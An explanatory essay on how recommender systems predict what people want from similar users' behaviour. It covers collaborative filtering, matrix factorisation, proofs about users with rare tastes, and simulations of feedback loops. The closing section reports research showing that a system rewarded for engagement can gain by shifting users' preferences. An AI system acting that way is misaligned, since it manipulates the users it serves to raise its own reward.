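# The Ethics of Recommender Systems That Predict and Shape What Users Want from the Behaviour of Similar People

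## How recommenders guess what a person wants from other people's behaviour

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (films, posts, products) for a particular user. Netflix uses one to fill its home screen, Spotify uses one to suggest songs, and X, TikTok and Instagram use them to choose which posts a person sees first. Most of these systems rely heavily on peer-group data, meaning data about other people whom the system treats as similar to the user. For example, a film can reach the top of someone's screen because strangers with a similar viewing record watched it to the end.

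Recommenders are useful because nobody can browse a catalogue of tens of millions of songs. But the company that runs the system acts on a belief about what one person wants, and it formed that belief mostly by watching other people. Seeing recommendations based on that belief for years may also change what the person wants. Whether acting on the belief or changing what the person wants wrongs anyone depends a good deal on how the company forms the belief.

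### Averages, neighbours and vectors

The crudest method, demographic filtering, predicts what a user will like from the average choices of people of the same age, sex, location or other trait. *Hybrid Recommender Systems* (Burke, 2002), a survey of the field's techniques, cites Grundy, a 1979 program that recommended books, as an early example. Readers answered questions, and Grundy matched their answers to stereotypes that its designer had assembled by hand. Later systems took their groups from marketing research. All of these systems give the same suggestions to people with the same traits.

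Collaborative filtering compares records of people's past behaviour instead of their traits. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) describes an early system of this kind for Usenet, a worldwide collection of discussion boards with far more articles than anyone could read. Readers scored articles from 1 to 5. Servers then looked for pairs of readers whose past scores had matched, and used each reader's scores to predict the other's. The system assumed that people who agreed in the past would probably agree again. It needed no other facts about them, so readers could use pseudonyms without making the predictions any worse.

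Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, give the calculation in its general form. It has two steps. For each pair of users, compute a similarity between −1 and 1, usually the correlation between their ratings on the items that both have rated. Then combine the neighbours' opinions of the new item:

predicted rating = user's own mean + Σ [similarity × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's mean)] ÷ Σ |similarity|

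The means account for differences in how people use rating scales. A 4 is high praise from a reader who usually gives 2s, but we can't infer someone's preferences from a 4 if they give everything that rating.

Suppose a user called Ana has a mean rating of 3, and two people with records like hers have seen a film that she has not. Ben, whose similarity to Ana is 0.9, rated it 2 points above his own mean. Cem, whose similarity is only 0.3, rated it 1 point below his. The prediction for Ana is 3 + (0.9 × 2 − 0.3 × 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3) = 4.25. Ben's rating counts for more than Cem's because Ben has agreed with Ana more. Ratings from people who reliably disagree with her are useful too. If Deniz, whose similarity is −0.6, rated the film 1.5 points below his mean, including his rating raises the prediction to 4.33, because Ana probably won't dislike a film that Deniz dislikes.

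Now suppose that Ana is 22 and that women under 25 in her country gave the same film 2.5 on average. A demographic filter would predict 2.5 for Ana, and the film would probably never appear on her screen. The two methods might have agreed with other numbers, but the demographic filter would still make one prediction for every woman under 25 in the country, including those who would have loved the film. Ana's 4.25, by contrast, came from two particular people and would change if her own ratings did.

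The underlying assumption is empirical, and its inventors knew it might not always hold. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier study of five people reading newswire stories, which found hardly any correlation between their tastes. They suspected that five people were too few to produce a good match. They also thought that two readers could agree about technical articles and disagree about jokes, so they kept a separate table of ratings for each discussion board. Sharing a taste for something that everybody likes is poor evidence of similarity, so Breese and colleagues count a shared taste for something obscure much more heavily. They weight each item by the logarithm of (number of users ÷ number who rated that item), which is zero for an item that everyone has rated.

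Breese and colleagues also tested a method that sorted users into a small number of types and treated everyone within a type as having the same chances of liking each item. Across records of visits to Microsoft's website, television viewing and film ratings, this method usually predicted less accurately than one that compared individuals by correlation. The data are nearly thirty years old, but the result weakens the ethical defence that accurate prediction requires sorting people into types.

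A recommender can work from Ana's record alone. Content-based systems do this by looking for items whose described features match what the user already liked. Burke illustrates the drawback with a listener devoted to free jazz. Fans of free jazz may well enjoy avant-garde classical music, but the two share no performers, instruments or repertoire, so a content-based system cannot link them. A system that uses other people's behaviour can, because some people listen to both. Judging Ana by what strangers do is therefore more likely to show her something outside her habits.

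Comparing every user with every other gets slow when there are millions of them. Matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that became famous during a public contest to improve Netflix's predictions, avoids this comparison. It starts with a table of ratings that has a row for each user and a column for each item, with nearly every entry blank. Each user and each item gets a short list of numbers (a vector), arbitrary at first. To predict a rating, the method multiplies the user's first number by the item's first, the second by the second and so on, then adds up the results. If a user's vector is (2, 1) and a film's is (1.5, 1.2), the predicted rating is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.2 = 4.2. A computer repeatedly adjusts all the vectors until the predictions are as close as possible to the ratings people gave, then uses those vectors to predict the missing ratings.

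The prediction no longer refers to Ben and Cem directly, but their ratings still affect it because the film's numbers depend on how other people rated it. Nobody decided what the numbers represent. One may turn out to track a liking for violence, another something that has no name. With a single number per user, the method does little more than rank items by popularity. Each additional number allows finer distinctions, until the model starts fitting chance patterns in the data.

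### People with no record

These methods don't work for someone who has just signed up, because they have no ratings to correlate. Engineers call this the cold start. All four people in Resnick and colleagues' Minnesota trial noticed that the predictions were not much use at first. This early period is expensive for a business, because newcomers who see poor suggestions may leave before the system can offer better ones. Averages over a demographic group are the natural stopgap, since they need only the information a sign-up form collects.

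*A Semi-Personalized System for User Cold Start Recommendation on Music Streaming Apps* (Briand, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2021) describes how Deezer, a music service with 14 million active users and 73 million tracks, began recommending music to new users in 2020. Each established user already had a vector, which in one version consisted of 256 numbers produced by matrix factorisation. Newcomers gave their age and country when they registered. A neural network then estimated each newcomer's vector from the average vector of existing users in the same age class, the average for the same country, and whatever the newcomer had done on the first day, such as streams, skips and artists picked from an opening menu. Deezer had also divided its established users into 1,000 segments, and it recommended the most popular tracks from the segment nearest to the newcomer's estimated vector.

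The researchers then checked 50 suggested tracks per person against what 10,000 new users played over the following 30 days. With segments, 22.75% of the suggestions were tracks that the person went on to play. The figure was 8.92% for a plain popularity chart and 9.58% for suggestions from each newcomer's own estimated vector, without the segment. The segments' large advantage over individual vectors depended on how Deezer built the vectors. With the matrix-factorisation version, segments and individual vectors performed almost equally well, at 19.00% and 18.50%.

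About one newcomer in twenty did nothing on the first day, so Deezer had only their age and country to go on. For them the figure was 17.74%, roughly twice what the chart achieved across all newcomers. Age and country evidently help predict musical taste, at least among the people in this test, all of whom went on to play 50 or more tracks in their first month. The data therefore exclude newcomers who gave up early, perhaps because the suggestions were bad. In a month-long trial on the live service, newcomers streamed and saved the displayed playlists more often under the new system than under Deezer's previous method, which had used country and some in-house rules.

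More recent evidence suggests that demographic guesses play a smaller role. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) reports an online test in which a comment recommender started either with no assumption about what would appeal or with a guess based on gender. Overall, the gender guess raised clicks slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The starting guesses made a statistically significant difference only for comments with little feedback so far and in certain age and gender groups. This is roughly what one would expect, since a group average is most useful when nothing else is available and becomes less useful as data on behaviour accumulates.

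### From a prediction to a feed

On a large platform, predicting what a user wants is one part of a longer process. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, describe its usual steps. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate selection then cuts what remains, possibly billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit the user. Ranking scores each of these. Re-ranking then compares the top items with one another, for example to break up a run of posts on the same topic.

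Ranking is where most of the personalisation happens, and the score is typically a weighted sum of predicted actions. The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified version for a social media feed, in which Pr means "the probability of":

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

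An invented example shows how the weights affect ranking. Suppose Ana has a 30% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 2% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it, and she will look at it for a tenth of a minute. The photo scores 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.86. She has only a 10% chance of liking an angry post about parking, but a 15% chance of commenting on it and a 5% chance of sharing it, and she will look at it for a fifth of a minute. Even after a deduction for a 5% chance of being clickbait, the post scores 0.10 + 0.45 + 0.50 + 0.80 − 0.50 = 1.35, so it ranks above the photo. The probabilities come largely from what similar people did with similar posts, but on the short-video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), the company's business goals determine the weights. A feed can therefore predict Ana's behaviour perfectly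 and still rank a post she likes less above one she likes more.

The newest systems keep this outline and change the machinery inside it. X released the code for its current feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), with a ranking model adapted from Grok-1, a language model. In the notes to the code, xAI's *x algorithm*, the feed draws both on accounts that the user follows and on posts from the rest of the platform. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, predicts the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, and the final score is again a weighted combination. (Engagement here means recorded behaviour such as clicks, plays, likes and viewing time, which systems use as a sign of preference.)

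Matrix factorisation represents Ana as a single vector, which doesn't record the order in which she did things. Newer sequence models take the ordered list of her actions and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Burke describes a steak-eater who becomes vegetarian but keeps getting steakhouse recommendations until enough new ratings accumulate to outweigh the old ones. A model that reads recent actions in order can in principle respond much sooner. It still relies on other people's behaviour, because it can predict what follows a certain run of likes and skips from the many similar runs in its training data. Sequence models are now also used to select candidates. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that a generative model supplies the candidates for 57% of what users see on the short-video app Kwai in Brazil. Those candidates still go through ranking and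 re-ranking.

This makes it harder to say why Ana got a particular post. With the neighbour formula, an engineer could name Ben and Cem as the reason. Mintlify's documentation page *Welcome to the X For You Feed Algorithm* describes a model that learns relevance "entirely from user engagement sequences", with no hand-designed features. But xAI's notes list followed topics, the IP address and mutual follows among the facts the system gathers about a viewer, so "entirely" can be true of the ranking network at most. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argues in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that the release is less transparent than one might assume. Earlier code spelled out certain preferences in lines that anyone could read, but a trained model now controls the selection.

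### Groups that nobody entered

Leaving a trait out of the data does not keep it out of the predictions. A film service might not record its users' sex, in a country where women on average rate romances higher and men rate war films higher. Vectors that predict ratings well will still separate people who love romances from people who love war films, and so will partly separate women from men. Traits can also be inferred from ratings. Shafiloo, Kaedi and Pourmiri (2021), in *Predicting user demographics based on interest analysis*, set out to predict the age and gender of users of MovieLens, a film-rating site, from their ratings alone.

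Burke thought in 2002 that demographic recommenders would stay rare, because people are reluctant to disclose the most predictive facts about themselves. This assumed that a system would have to ask. Brown points out that recommenders can pick up age, gender and race as a side effect of looking for patterns, and mentions the Black viewers who complained in 2018 that Netflix seemed to match films to their race. Some systems may guess such traits openly. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, by a developer who went through X's code, reports a step that gives the viewer a gender label with a confidence score. This is one person's reading of a partial release, and it doesn't establish how much the label affects what anyone sees.

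Often, though, the groups match no social category. Brown's example, taken from earlier work on the ethics of recommenders, is a set of users who recently bought a novelty sweater. That purchase may predict their next one better than their age or gender does, but hardly anyone would call it part of who they are. Deezer's segments fall between such groups and social categories. The company groups users by what they listen to, then describes each segment by its most common country, age class and genres, such as "France, 18–24, rap and hip-hop" or "Germany, 35–49, Schlager and pop". A 50-year-old Belgian who listens to the same kind of music as the first segment therefore belongs to it too.

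Brown calls the reasoning in all these cases actuarial, meaning that it infers something about one person from how often the same thing is true of a group they belong to. Insurers reason this way too, but a young driver who pays more for a policy at least knows it is because of their age group. Someone whose feed depends on an unnamed cluster can hardly dispute being in it.

### Four things called "preference"

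Engineers say that these systems predict preferences, and critics say that they get preferences wrong. The two sides are often talking about different things.

Recommenders mostly record what people do. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour in the normal course of use that is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or somebody else, a definition that leaves room for the correlation to be loose. Brown gives the example of a person who stops at a video for twelve seconds. She may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or looked up because her husband was talking. The system would record the same thing in each case. On the platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, a video replays until the user scrolls on, so a phone left on a table could look like strong interest. Engagement can also mislead about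 whole groups. Stray and colleagues note that if older people read more slowly, viewing time will make them look more satisfied than they are.

Recommenders can also use what people say they like. GroupLens relied on scores that readers typed in. Today's platforms collect these judgements through surveys, as when Facebook asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, but only a tiny fraction of users are ever asked, and engagement data are many orders of magnitude more plentiful.

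On reflection, people also have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires, such as wanting not to want gossip videos. Brown holds that behaviour is a poor guide to these. What is good for a person may be different again. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do when it can infer that a user has an eating disorder and research shows that dieting videos harm such people, but the user has asked to see them. All four could differ for this user. She might open every dieting video that appears, but name cooking programmes in a survey as what she enjoys. On reflection, she might wish that she wanted to follow her sister's strict training plan, and what would be good for her may be none of these.

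A system can predict the first of these very well without serving the other three, so evidence that people regret what they watched does not show that the prediction was inaccurate. The objections to peer-based recommendation raise three questions. The first is whether the guess fails some people. The neighbour formula needs users with similar tastes, and Burke already mentions "gray sheep", users whose tastes fall between the established groups. There is now also a mathematical proof about people with rare combinations of taste. The second question is whether the guess changes people. Resnick and colleagues assumed that most preferences stay fairly stable, which was reasonable for a tool that put scores next to newsgroup articles but is less obviously so for a feed that someone looks at for hours a day. The third is whether it is wrong to presume what Ana wants because of what Ben did, even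 if the guess is accurate and changes nobody.

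## Mathematical results on users whose tastes are rare

Collaborative filtering uses other people's tastes to predict what a user will like and dislike. If most people who love slasher films dislike Christmas musicals, a system that knows Ana loves slasher films will infer that she dislikes Christmas musicals, and it will usually be right. But Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* that a standard matrix-factorisation model can be unable to recommend two such films together to anyone, even someone who gave both top marks.

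The combination is rare, but both films may be very popular, so this problem differs from that of a new user with no record or an obscure film with no ratings.

### Joint accessibility

Suppose a matrix-factorisation system scores each item by the dot product of the user's vector and the item's vector, then shows the user the K items with the highest scores. Guo and colleagues call a set of K items jointly accessible if at least one possible user vector gives those items the K highest scores. A model satisfies joint accessibility if every set of K items is jointly accessible. Because the definition covers every possible user vector, no rating history will make the system show a user a set that is not jointly accessible.

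The smallest case has four films, two numbers per vector and two recommendations per user. The films are a slasher film at (1, 0), a western at (0, 1), a Christmas musical at (−1, 0) and a documentary at (0, −1). The slasher film and the musical are opposite each other because people who like one tend to dislike the other. For a user with the vector (a, b), the four scores are a, b, −a and −b. The system would recommend the slasher film and the musical together only if a and −a were both greater than b and −b. That can't happen, because one of a and −a is always zero or less, and one of b and −b is always zero or more. The closest a user can get is the vector (0, 0), where all four films tie at zero.

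Ana can't fix this by changing her ratings. Suppose she gives the slasher film and the musical a 1 each and the other two films a 0. The vector that best fits those ratings is (0, 0), which would also fit someone with no preferences. If she rates the slasher film higher, the first number in her vector rises, and her predicted score for the musical falls by the same amount.

A general test covers larger cases. Add up the vectors of the K items in a list, do this for every possible list of K items, and plot all the sums. Then draw their convex hull, which in two dimensions is the shape of a rubber band stretched around all the points. A set S is jointly accessible if and only if its sum is a corner (a vertex) of that shape:

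Σ<sub>i∈S</sub> v<sub>i</sub> is a vertex of conv{ Σ<sub>i∈T</sub> v<sub>i</sub> : T ⊆ {1, …, n}, |T| = K }

Here v<sub>i</sub> is the vector of item i, n is the number of items, and T runs over all possible lists. The test works because a user's total score for a list is the user's vector times the list's sum, and only a corner can have a higher score than every other point for some user vector. With the four films, four of the six pairs have sums at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other two pairs, the slasher film with the musical and the western with the documentary, each add up to (0, 0), in the middle of the square.

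The theorem is about exact lists, and a slightly longer list can sometimes avoid the problem it describes. With three recommendations, a user at (0, 1) gets the western first, then the slasher film and the musical tied for second, ahead of the documentary. Ana would see both her favourites, but below a western she may have no interest in.

### What trained models did

How often this matters depends on where training places the item vectors. Guo and colleagues first simulated 69,878 users and 10,677 items, giving each user two unrelated interests. They trained a standard model, with one vector per user, on a noisy sample of ratings, then took each user's top two recommendations from the 400 most popular items. Of the 79,800 possible pairs, the model recommended 35.7% to at least one user, whereas recommendations based on users' true interests would have covered 53.5%. The model also recommended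 the most similar pairs more than ten times as often as the least similar ones. Recommendations based on true interests would have included dissimilar pairs almost as often as similar ones.

A second simulation had 20,000 users and five topics, with the items of one topic placed far from all the others. A fifth of the users were a "minority" who liked that topic and one mainstream topic equally. Over 99% of the recommendations these users received came from the minority topic, although a share of about 45% would have matched their true tastes. Those tastes would have produced a mixed pair 30% of the time, but the model never produced one. Guo and colleagues think cultural minorities could be in this position if other users dislike items specific to the minority's culture. Because the researchers built the opposition between topics into the data, the simulation shows how badly a model can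 serve such users but not how many of them there are.

On real ratings from MovieLens, the model could recommend 89% of the 400 most-rated films individually, but it recommended only 8.1% of the possible pairs of these films to any user. The 8.1% is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many pairs a perfect recommender would have shown. The figure should be low if most people's two favourites come from the same few dozen hits. In a more informative test, the researchers took each pair and searched for a vector that would represent a user who likes only those two films. For most pairs of films that the model could recommend individually, they found no such vector, though their search was approximate and may have missed some.

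Ahn and Lin's *Break Out of a Pigeonhole* (2023) studies stereotyping in film recommenders by comparing the genres people watched with the genres recommended to them. Simpler algorithms pushed people towards typical preferences more than complex ones did. Stereotyping and bias were worst for users with atypical tastes and for groups such as women and older users. Giving stereotyped users more weight in the training data reduced the problem, which suggests that it comes from the mix of people in the data as well as from the geometry.

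### Several vectors per user

Guo and colleagues' remedy is to give each user several vectors and score each item by whichever vector suits it best:

score of item j = max(u<sub>1</sub>·v<sub>j</sub>, u<sub>2</sub>·v<sub>j</sub>, …, u<sub>m</sub>·v<sub>j</sub>)

If Ana has two vectors, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the slasher film scores 1 on the first and −1 on the second, so its final score is the higher number, 1. The musical also gets 1, from the second vector. The western and the documentary get 0 on both, so the system recommends the two films Ana loves.

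The general theorem requires each user to have at least as many vectors as there are recommended items (m ≥ K), and each item to be able to come first on its own. For each item in the desired set, the proof uses a vector that ranks that item first. Scaling these vectors so that their top scores are equal prevents any item outside the set from beating those inside it. The scaling requires positive top scores, which are always possible if all item vectors have the same length. Guaranteeing a list of ten would take ten vectors per user, though fewer may be enough for most people.

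The system still bases its predictions on other people's behaviour, but it can now compare Ana with slasher fans for one purpose and with fans of musicals for another, without inferring her dislikes from either group.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable vectors exist, and a system still has to learn them. *Can One Embedding Fit All?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that a system can. Across four datasets, people with broader interests generally got worse recommendations. Some of that gap is probably unavoidable, since it is harder to guess the next choice of someone who watches ten genres than of someone who watches one. But the gap narrowed when the researchers gave users several vectors, so relying on a single vector caused at least part of it.

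Learning the vectors has proved difficult. The survey *Multi-Interest Recommendation* (2025) reports that a user's vectors tend to collapse into similar ones, which brings back the original problem. *GemiRec* (2025) found relatively severe collapse in ComiRec, a well-known earlier model of this type, and less in its own model. According to *MIMA* (2026), existing methods also produce scores that are not comparable across interests. If Ana's scores for slasher films run higher than her scores for musicals, slasher films could still fill her whole list.

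### What a user can reach by changing ratings

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked whether users can use their ratings to get an item recommended to them. An item is reachable for a user if some permitted change to that user's ratings would make the system recommend it. The user may be allowed to revise old ratings, or only to rate whatever the system shows next. Dean and colleagues define a user's recourse as the share of unseen items that the user can reach, and availability as the share of all items that at least one user can reach.

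When the system recommends one item at a time, an item is available only if its vector is a corner of the convex hull of all the item vectors. If a fifth film were added to the earlier example at (0.3, 0.2), one of the other four would score higher for every user with a nonzero vector, so the fifth would never come first for any of them.

Even if every film is available to someone, Ana may not be able to reach them all. She is guaranteed to reach them only if she can change at least as many ratings as her vector has numbers, and if those ratings are for sufficiently different films. The guarantee also assumes that she can enter any number as a rating, but a real scale stops at five stars.

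Dean and colleagues then audited models trained on 10 million MovieLens ratings of 10,681 films. For users who had seen fewer than 100 films, about 60% of the films passed the test when the vectors had 16 numbers, and about 99% passed when they had 256 or more. These are minimum figures, because the test can miss films that are available. The films that failed had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the rest, although some equally unpopular films passed. When users could react to only five new films, however, they could reach more films in the models with shorter vectors, because five ratings can't move a vector of 512 numbers very far.

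Every item can be made reachable without reducing accuracy. In *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021) add one number to each item's vector so that all the item vectors have the same length, and add a zero to each user's vector. The zero cancels the new number, so every prediction stays the same. The items now lie on a sphere, so each is a corner of the hull, and a user who can change enough varied ratings can reach any of them. This doesn't solve the problem for combinations of items. The four films in the original example already lie on a circle, but the slasher film and the musical still can't appear together.

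The choice of model also affects how much users can change their recommendations. Curmei and colleagues measured how closely a film's chance of being recommended followed its average rating, where 1 is a perfect match. For matrix factorisation, the figure was 0.87 by default and 0.57 if users did everything they could to get the film recommended. For a model based on neighbouring items, it was 0.95 by default and 0.94 with the same effort, so users could hardly weaken the link between ratings and recommendations.

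### Longer vectors and small groups

Two numbers per vector is an artificially tight limit, and real systems use far more. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) cites an older result that 2k + 1 numbers are enough to make every set of k items retrievable, if the items can be placed freely. Five numbers are therefore enough for every pair of films, however many films there are. So Guo and colleagues' impossibility result depends on how the items are arranged, and their theorem proves only that bad arrangements exist.

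The five-number arrangement would be useless in practice. For 400 films, the construction guarantees a gap of only about 3.5 trillionths between the scores of wanted and unwanted films, and a tiny change in the data could erase it. Larger gaps need longer vectors, especially when the lists are long. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculate the minimum vector length for retrieving every possible list from a million items with a moderate gap. It is 52 numbers for lists of 10, 425 for lists of 100 and 3,296 for lists of 1,000. A feed that shows a few posts at a time is well within these limits. The candidate-selection step, which picks hundreds or thousands of items, may not be, although no platform needs every possible list of 1,000.

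Short vectors also restrict recommendations in less extreme cases. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, proved that vectors of d numbers allow at most n<sup>2d</sup> different rankings of n items. Their bound covers any model that multiplies a user vector by an item vector, even if neural networks produce the vectors. In their experiments, models with short vectors recommended more of the popular items and used less of the catalogue. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed substantially in how much of the catalogue they used, so a developer who chose between them on accuracy alone could easily pick the one that used less.

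Longer vectors also don't help if training doesn't make use of them. In their simulated data, Guo and colleagues found that a suitable user vector usually existed for a given pair when vectors had 64 numbers, but the recommendations users actually received covered no more pairs than before, even with 128 numbers. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) similarly reports that text search models often perform far below what the arrangement of documents would allow. The learning method may therefore matter more than the geometry in trained systems.

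Learning can also erase a small group's tastes. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study a majority and a minority who like entirely different items. Suppose 90 people like only a blockbuster and 10 like only a niche film. The strength of each pattern in the data (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people who share it, which is about 9.5 for the blockbuster and 3.2 for the niche film. A model that can keep only one pattern keeps the stronger one, so it predicts no interest in the niche film from anyone, including the 10 who love it. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that if a system never observes the minority's ratings of the items they like, the simplest way of filling in missing ratings sets all of those ratings to zero. The remedy here is to show the minority a few more niche items rather than to use longer vectors.

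All of these theorems take people's tastes as given. They can show that Ana won't be recommended the musical alongside the slasher film, but not whether she would eventually stop wanting musicals.

### Newer models

The sequence models now common in large feeds can have the same problem. *Don't Waste It* (2025) describes the conventional design, in which a neural network turns the user's history into a single vector and the system still scores items by multiplying vectors. The user's vector changes as they act, so Ana might get slasher films on Friday and musicals on Sunday, but the old limit still applies within any one list.

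Diffusion models, which build a recommendation from random noise, offer one way around this problem. A model run twice on the same user's history can produce different items, and *When Diffusion Recommenders Stop Sampling* (2026) combines the results of several runs into one list. Its model gave more varied and more accurate recommendations than the alternatives it was tested against.

Instead of scoring each item with a single multiplication, generative recommenders spell it out as a series of code tokens, much as a language model spells out a word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?* that this frees these systems from the limits of vector length. Weller and colleagues had devised a test with questions such as "who likes apples?", in which every pair of documents is the right answer to some question. Bracher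 (2026) reports in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* that two generative systems found 92% and 99% of the right documents on this test, while single-vector models found under 3%. But the test covers text search, where people state exactly what they want, whereas a recommender has to infer it from their behaviour.

Hou, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expressiveness Limits of Autoregressive Semantic ID Generation in Generative Recommendation*, describe a further weakness, specific to generative recommenders. Items whose codes begin with the same tokens share most of the calculation behind their scores. When two items differed only in the last token, their predicted probabilities were almost perfectly correlated across users. Users who differ from the majority again lose out, because if the model ranks one of these items above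 the other for Alice, it will probably do the same for Bob, even if he prefers the reverse.

The same structure can also group items that should be kept apart. Suppose one group likes films 1 and 2, and another likes films 2 and 3. A model that gives film 2 a code close to those of both other films must also place films 1 and 3 close together, though they have no fans in common. Hou and colleagues' proofs assume that the correlation they measured holds generally, and a model could in principle learn to separate such items at the last token. Their fix adds a token to the front of each code, so that several token sequences can lead to the same item. On Amazon reviews of instruments, scientific products and games, this improved a standard measure of ranking accuracy by an average of 3.45%.

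## Models and simulations of recommenders and users changing each other

If a system rarely shows Ana musicals, she may eventually stop wanting to see them. To study whether this happens, researchers model the feedback loop, in which recommendations influence users' choices and the system uses those choices to make its next recommendations. In some models, what the user wants can change, which is called a preference shift. Others keep wants fixed and track only what people watch or buy.

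Most of this work uses equations and simulated people, because a platform's logs record users' clicks rather than what they want, and nobody can rerun a user's past with a different feed. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and what it depends on, but not how common it is.

### Interest that grows with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, reduce the loop to a single user who has a level of interest μ in each item. The chance that she clicks on an item is 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−μ</sup>), which is 50% when μ is zero and approaches 100% as μ grows. Each time the system shows her the item, her interest changes:

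new interest = old interest + δ if she clicks, or old interest − δ if she doesn't

Suppose δ is 0.01 and Ana's interest in true-crime videos starts at 0.5. She clicks on 62% of them, so each showing raises her interest by 0.62 × 0.01 − 0.38 × 0.01 = 0.0024 on average. She clicks more as her interest grows, and by the time it reaches 2 she clicks on 88%, so each showing adds an average of 0.0076. If her interest in cookery videos starts at −0.5, she clicks on only 38% of them, so each showing lowers her interest by 0.0024 on average, and the drops get larger as her interest falls. Her two interests did not start far apart, but enough showings of both will almost certainly leave her devoted to true crime and averse to cookery.

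Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began, and they prove two theorems about items that the system keeps showing. The first says that an interest is degenerate if it has some chance of rising when it is high and some chance of falling when it is low. This condition is so weak that it holds even when δ is negative, where Ana tires of whatever she clicks on and her interest keeps returning towards zero, because an extremely long run of luck will eventually carry her interest past any limit. The second theorem matters more. It says that if each step has a maximum size, and the average step at the extremes points outwards by at least some fixed amount, then interest drifts without limit in one direction and never comes back.

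Whether real tastes behave like this is an empirical question. The paper also analyses a simpler rule, in which new interest = (1 + k) × old interest + b. If k is positive, interest rises or falls without limit from almost any starting point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b ÷ k as the system keeps showing the item. With k = −0.1 and b = 0.2, Ana's interest ends up at 2 whether it started at 0 or at 5. Entrenchment (tastes becoming narrower or harder to change) therefore depends on which of these patterns Ana's interest follows.

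When a user's interests do keep growing more extreme, the recommender affects how fast this happens. Jiang and colleagues simulated five systems, each choosing five items from 100 in each of 5,000 rounds. Interests moved fastest under a system given information about which items reinforced themselves most, and next fastest under one given the user's exact current interests. Two standard learning algorithms, which have to try items out to estimate what the user likes, were slower, and random recommendations were slowest. Under every system except the random one, the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. In this model accuracy speeds up entrenchment, so a company can't answer the charge that its feed entrenches interests by pointing to the feed's accuracy.

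Randomness is not a reliable remedy either. A little random noise made the system with perfect knowledge change interests faster, because the system happened to show items that affected interests more strongly, although more noise slowed the change again. Steadily adding new items worked better for the systems that explored, but the two systems with perfect knowledge kept pushing interests outwards however quickly new items arrived. An "item" in this model can also be a whole category, and a video app that gets new true-crime videos every minute seldom gets a new genre. A growing catalogue may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

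This model does not include Ben or Cem. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent of each other, which collaborative filtering does not do. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) summarises a 2021 model by Kalimeris and others that is closer to collaborative filtering. Its recommender resembles matrix factorisation, and users' tastes gradually move towards whatever it recommends. Engagement rises and tastes become less diverse.

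Lankireddy and colleagues model a recommender system that wrongly assumes tastes never change. Each recommendation moves the vector representing the user's tastes part of the way towards the item's vector, by a fraction that shrinks over time. In the long run, the system's estimate still comes to match the user's tastes. The system would then pass an accuracy test, although its estimate is right partly because the user's tastes have changed.

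Where she ends up depends on how strongly the system favours its best guess, a quantity they call a. Her tastes can only settle at a point y that equals the average of the items, weighted by how often the system shows each one to someone at y. Take the simplest case, with one item at 1 and another at −1. The condition becomes:

y = (e<sup>ay</sup> − e<sup>−ay</sup>) ÷ (e<sup>ay</sup> + e<sup>−ay</sup>)

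If a is 0.5, the only solution is 0, so Ana ends up in the middle wherever she began. If a is 2, she ends up near 0.96 or −0.96, and if she began in the middle, which one depends on chance in the first few recommendations. The cautious system also changes her if she started with a strong preference.

### Why a system can gain by changing its users

In the models so far, preference shifts are mostly a side effect of showing people what they already like. But a system rewarded for engagement over months can increase its reward by causing these shifts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that standard engagement measures neither reward nor penalize a change in preferences itself. A system could completely change someone's tastes and still score well if the person stayed engaged. Some tastes are also easier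 to satisfy, perhaps because more content suits them or because people who hold them strongly click more than people with lukewarm tastes.

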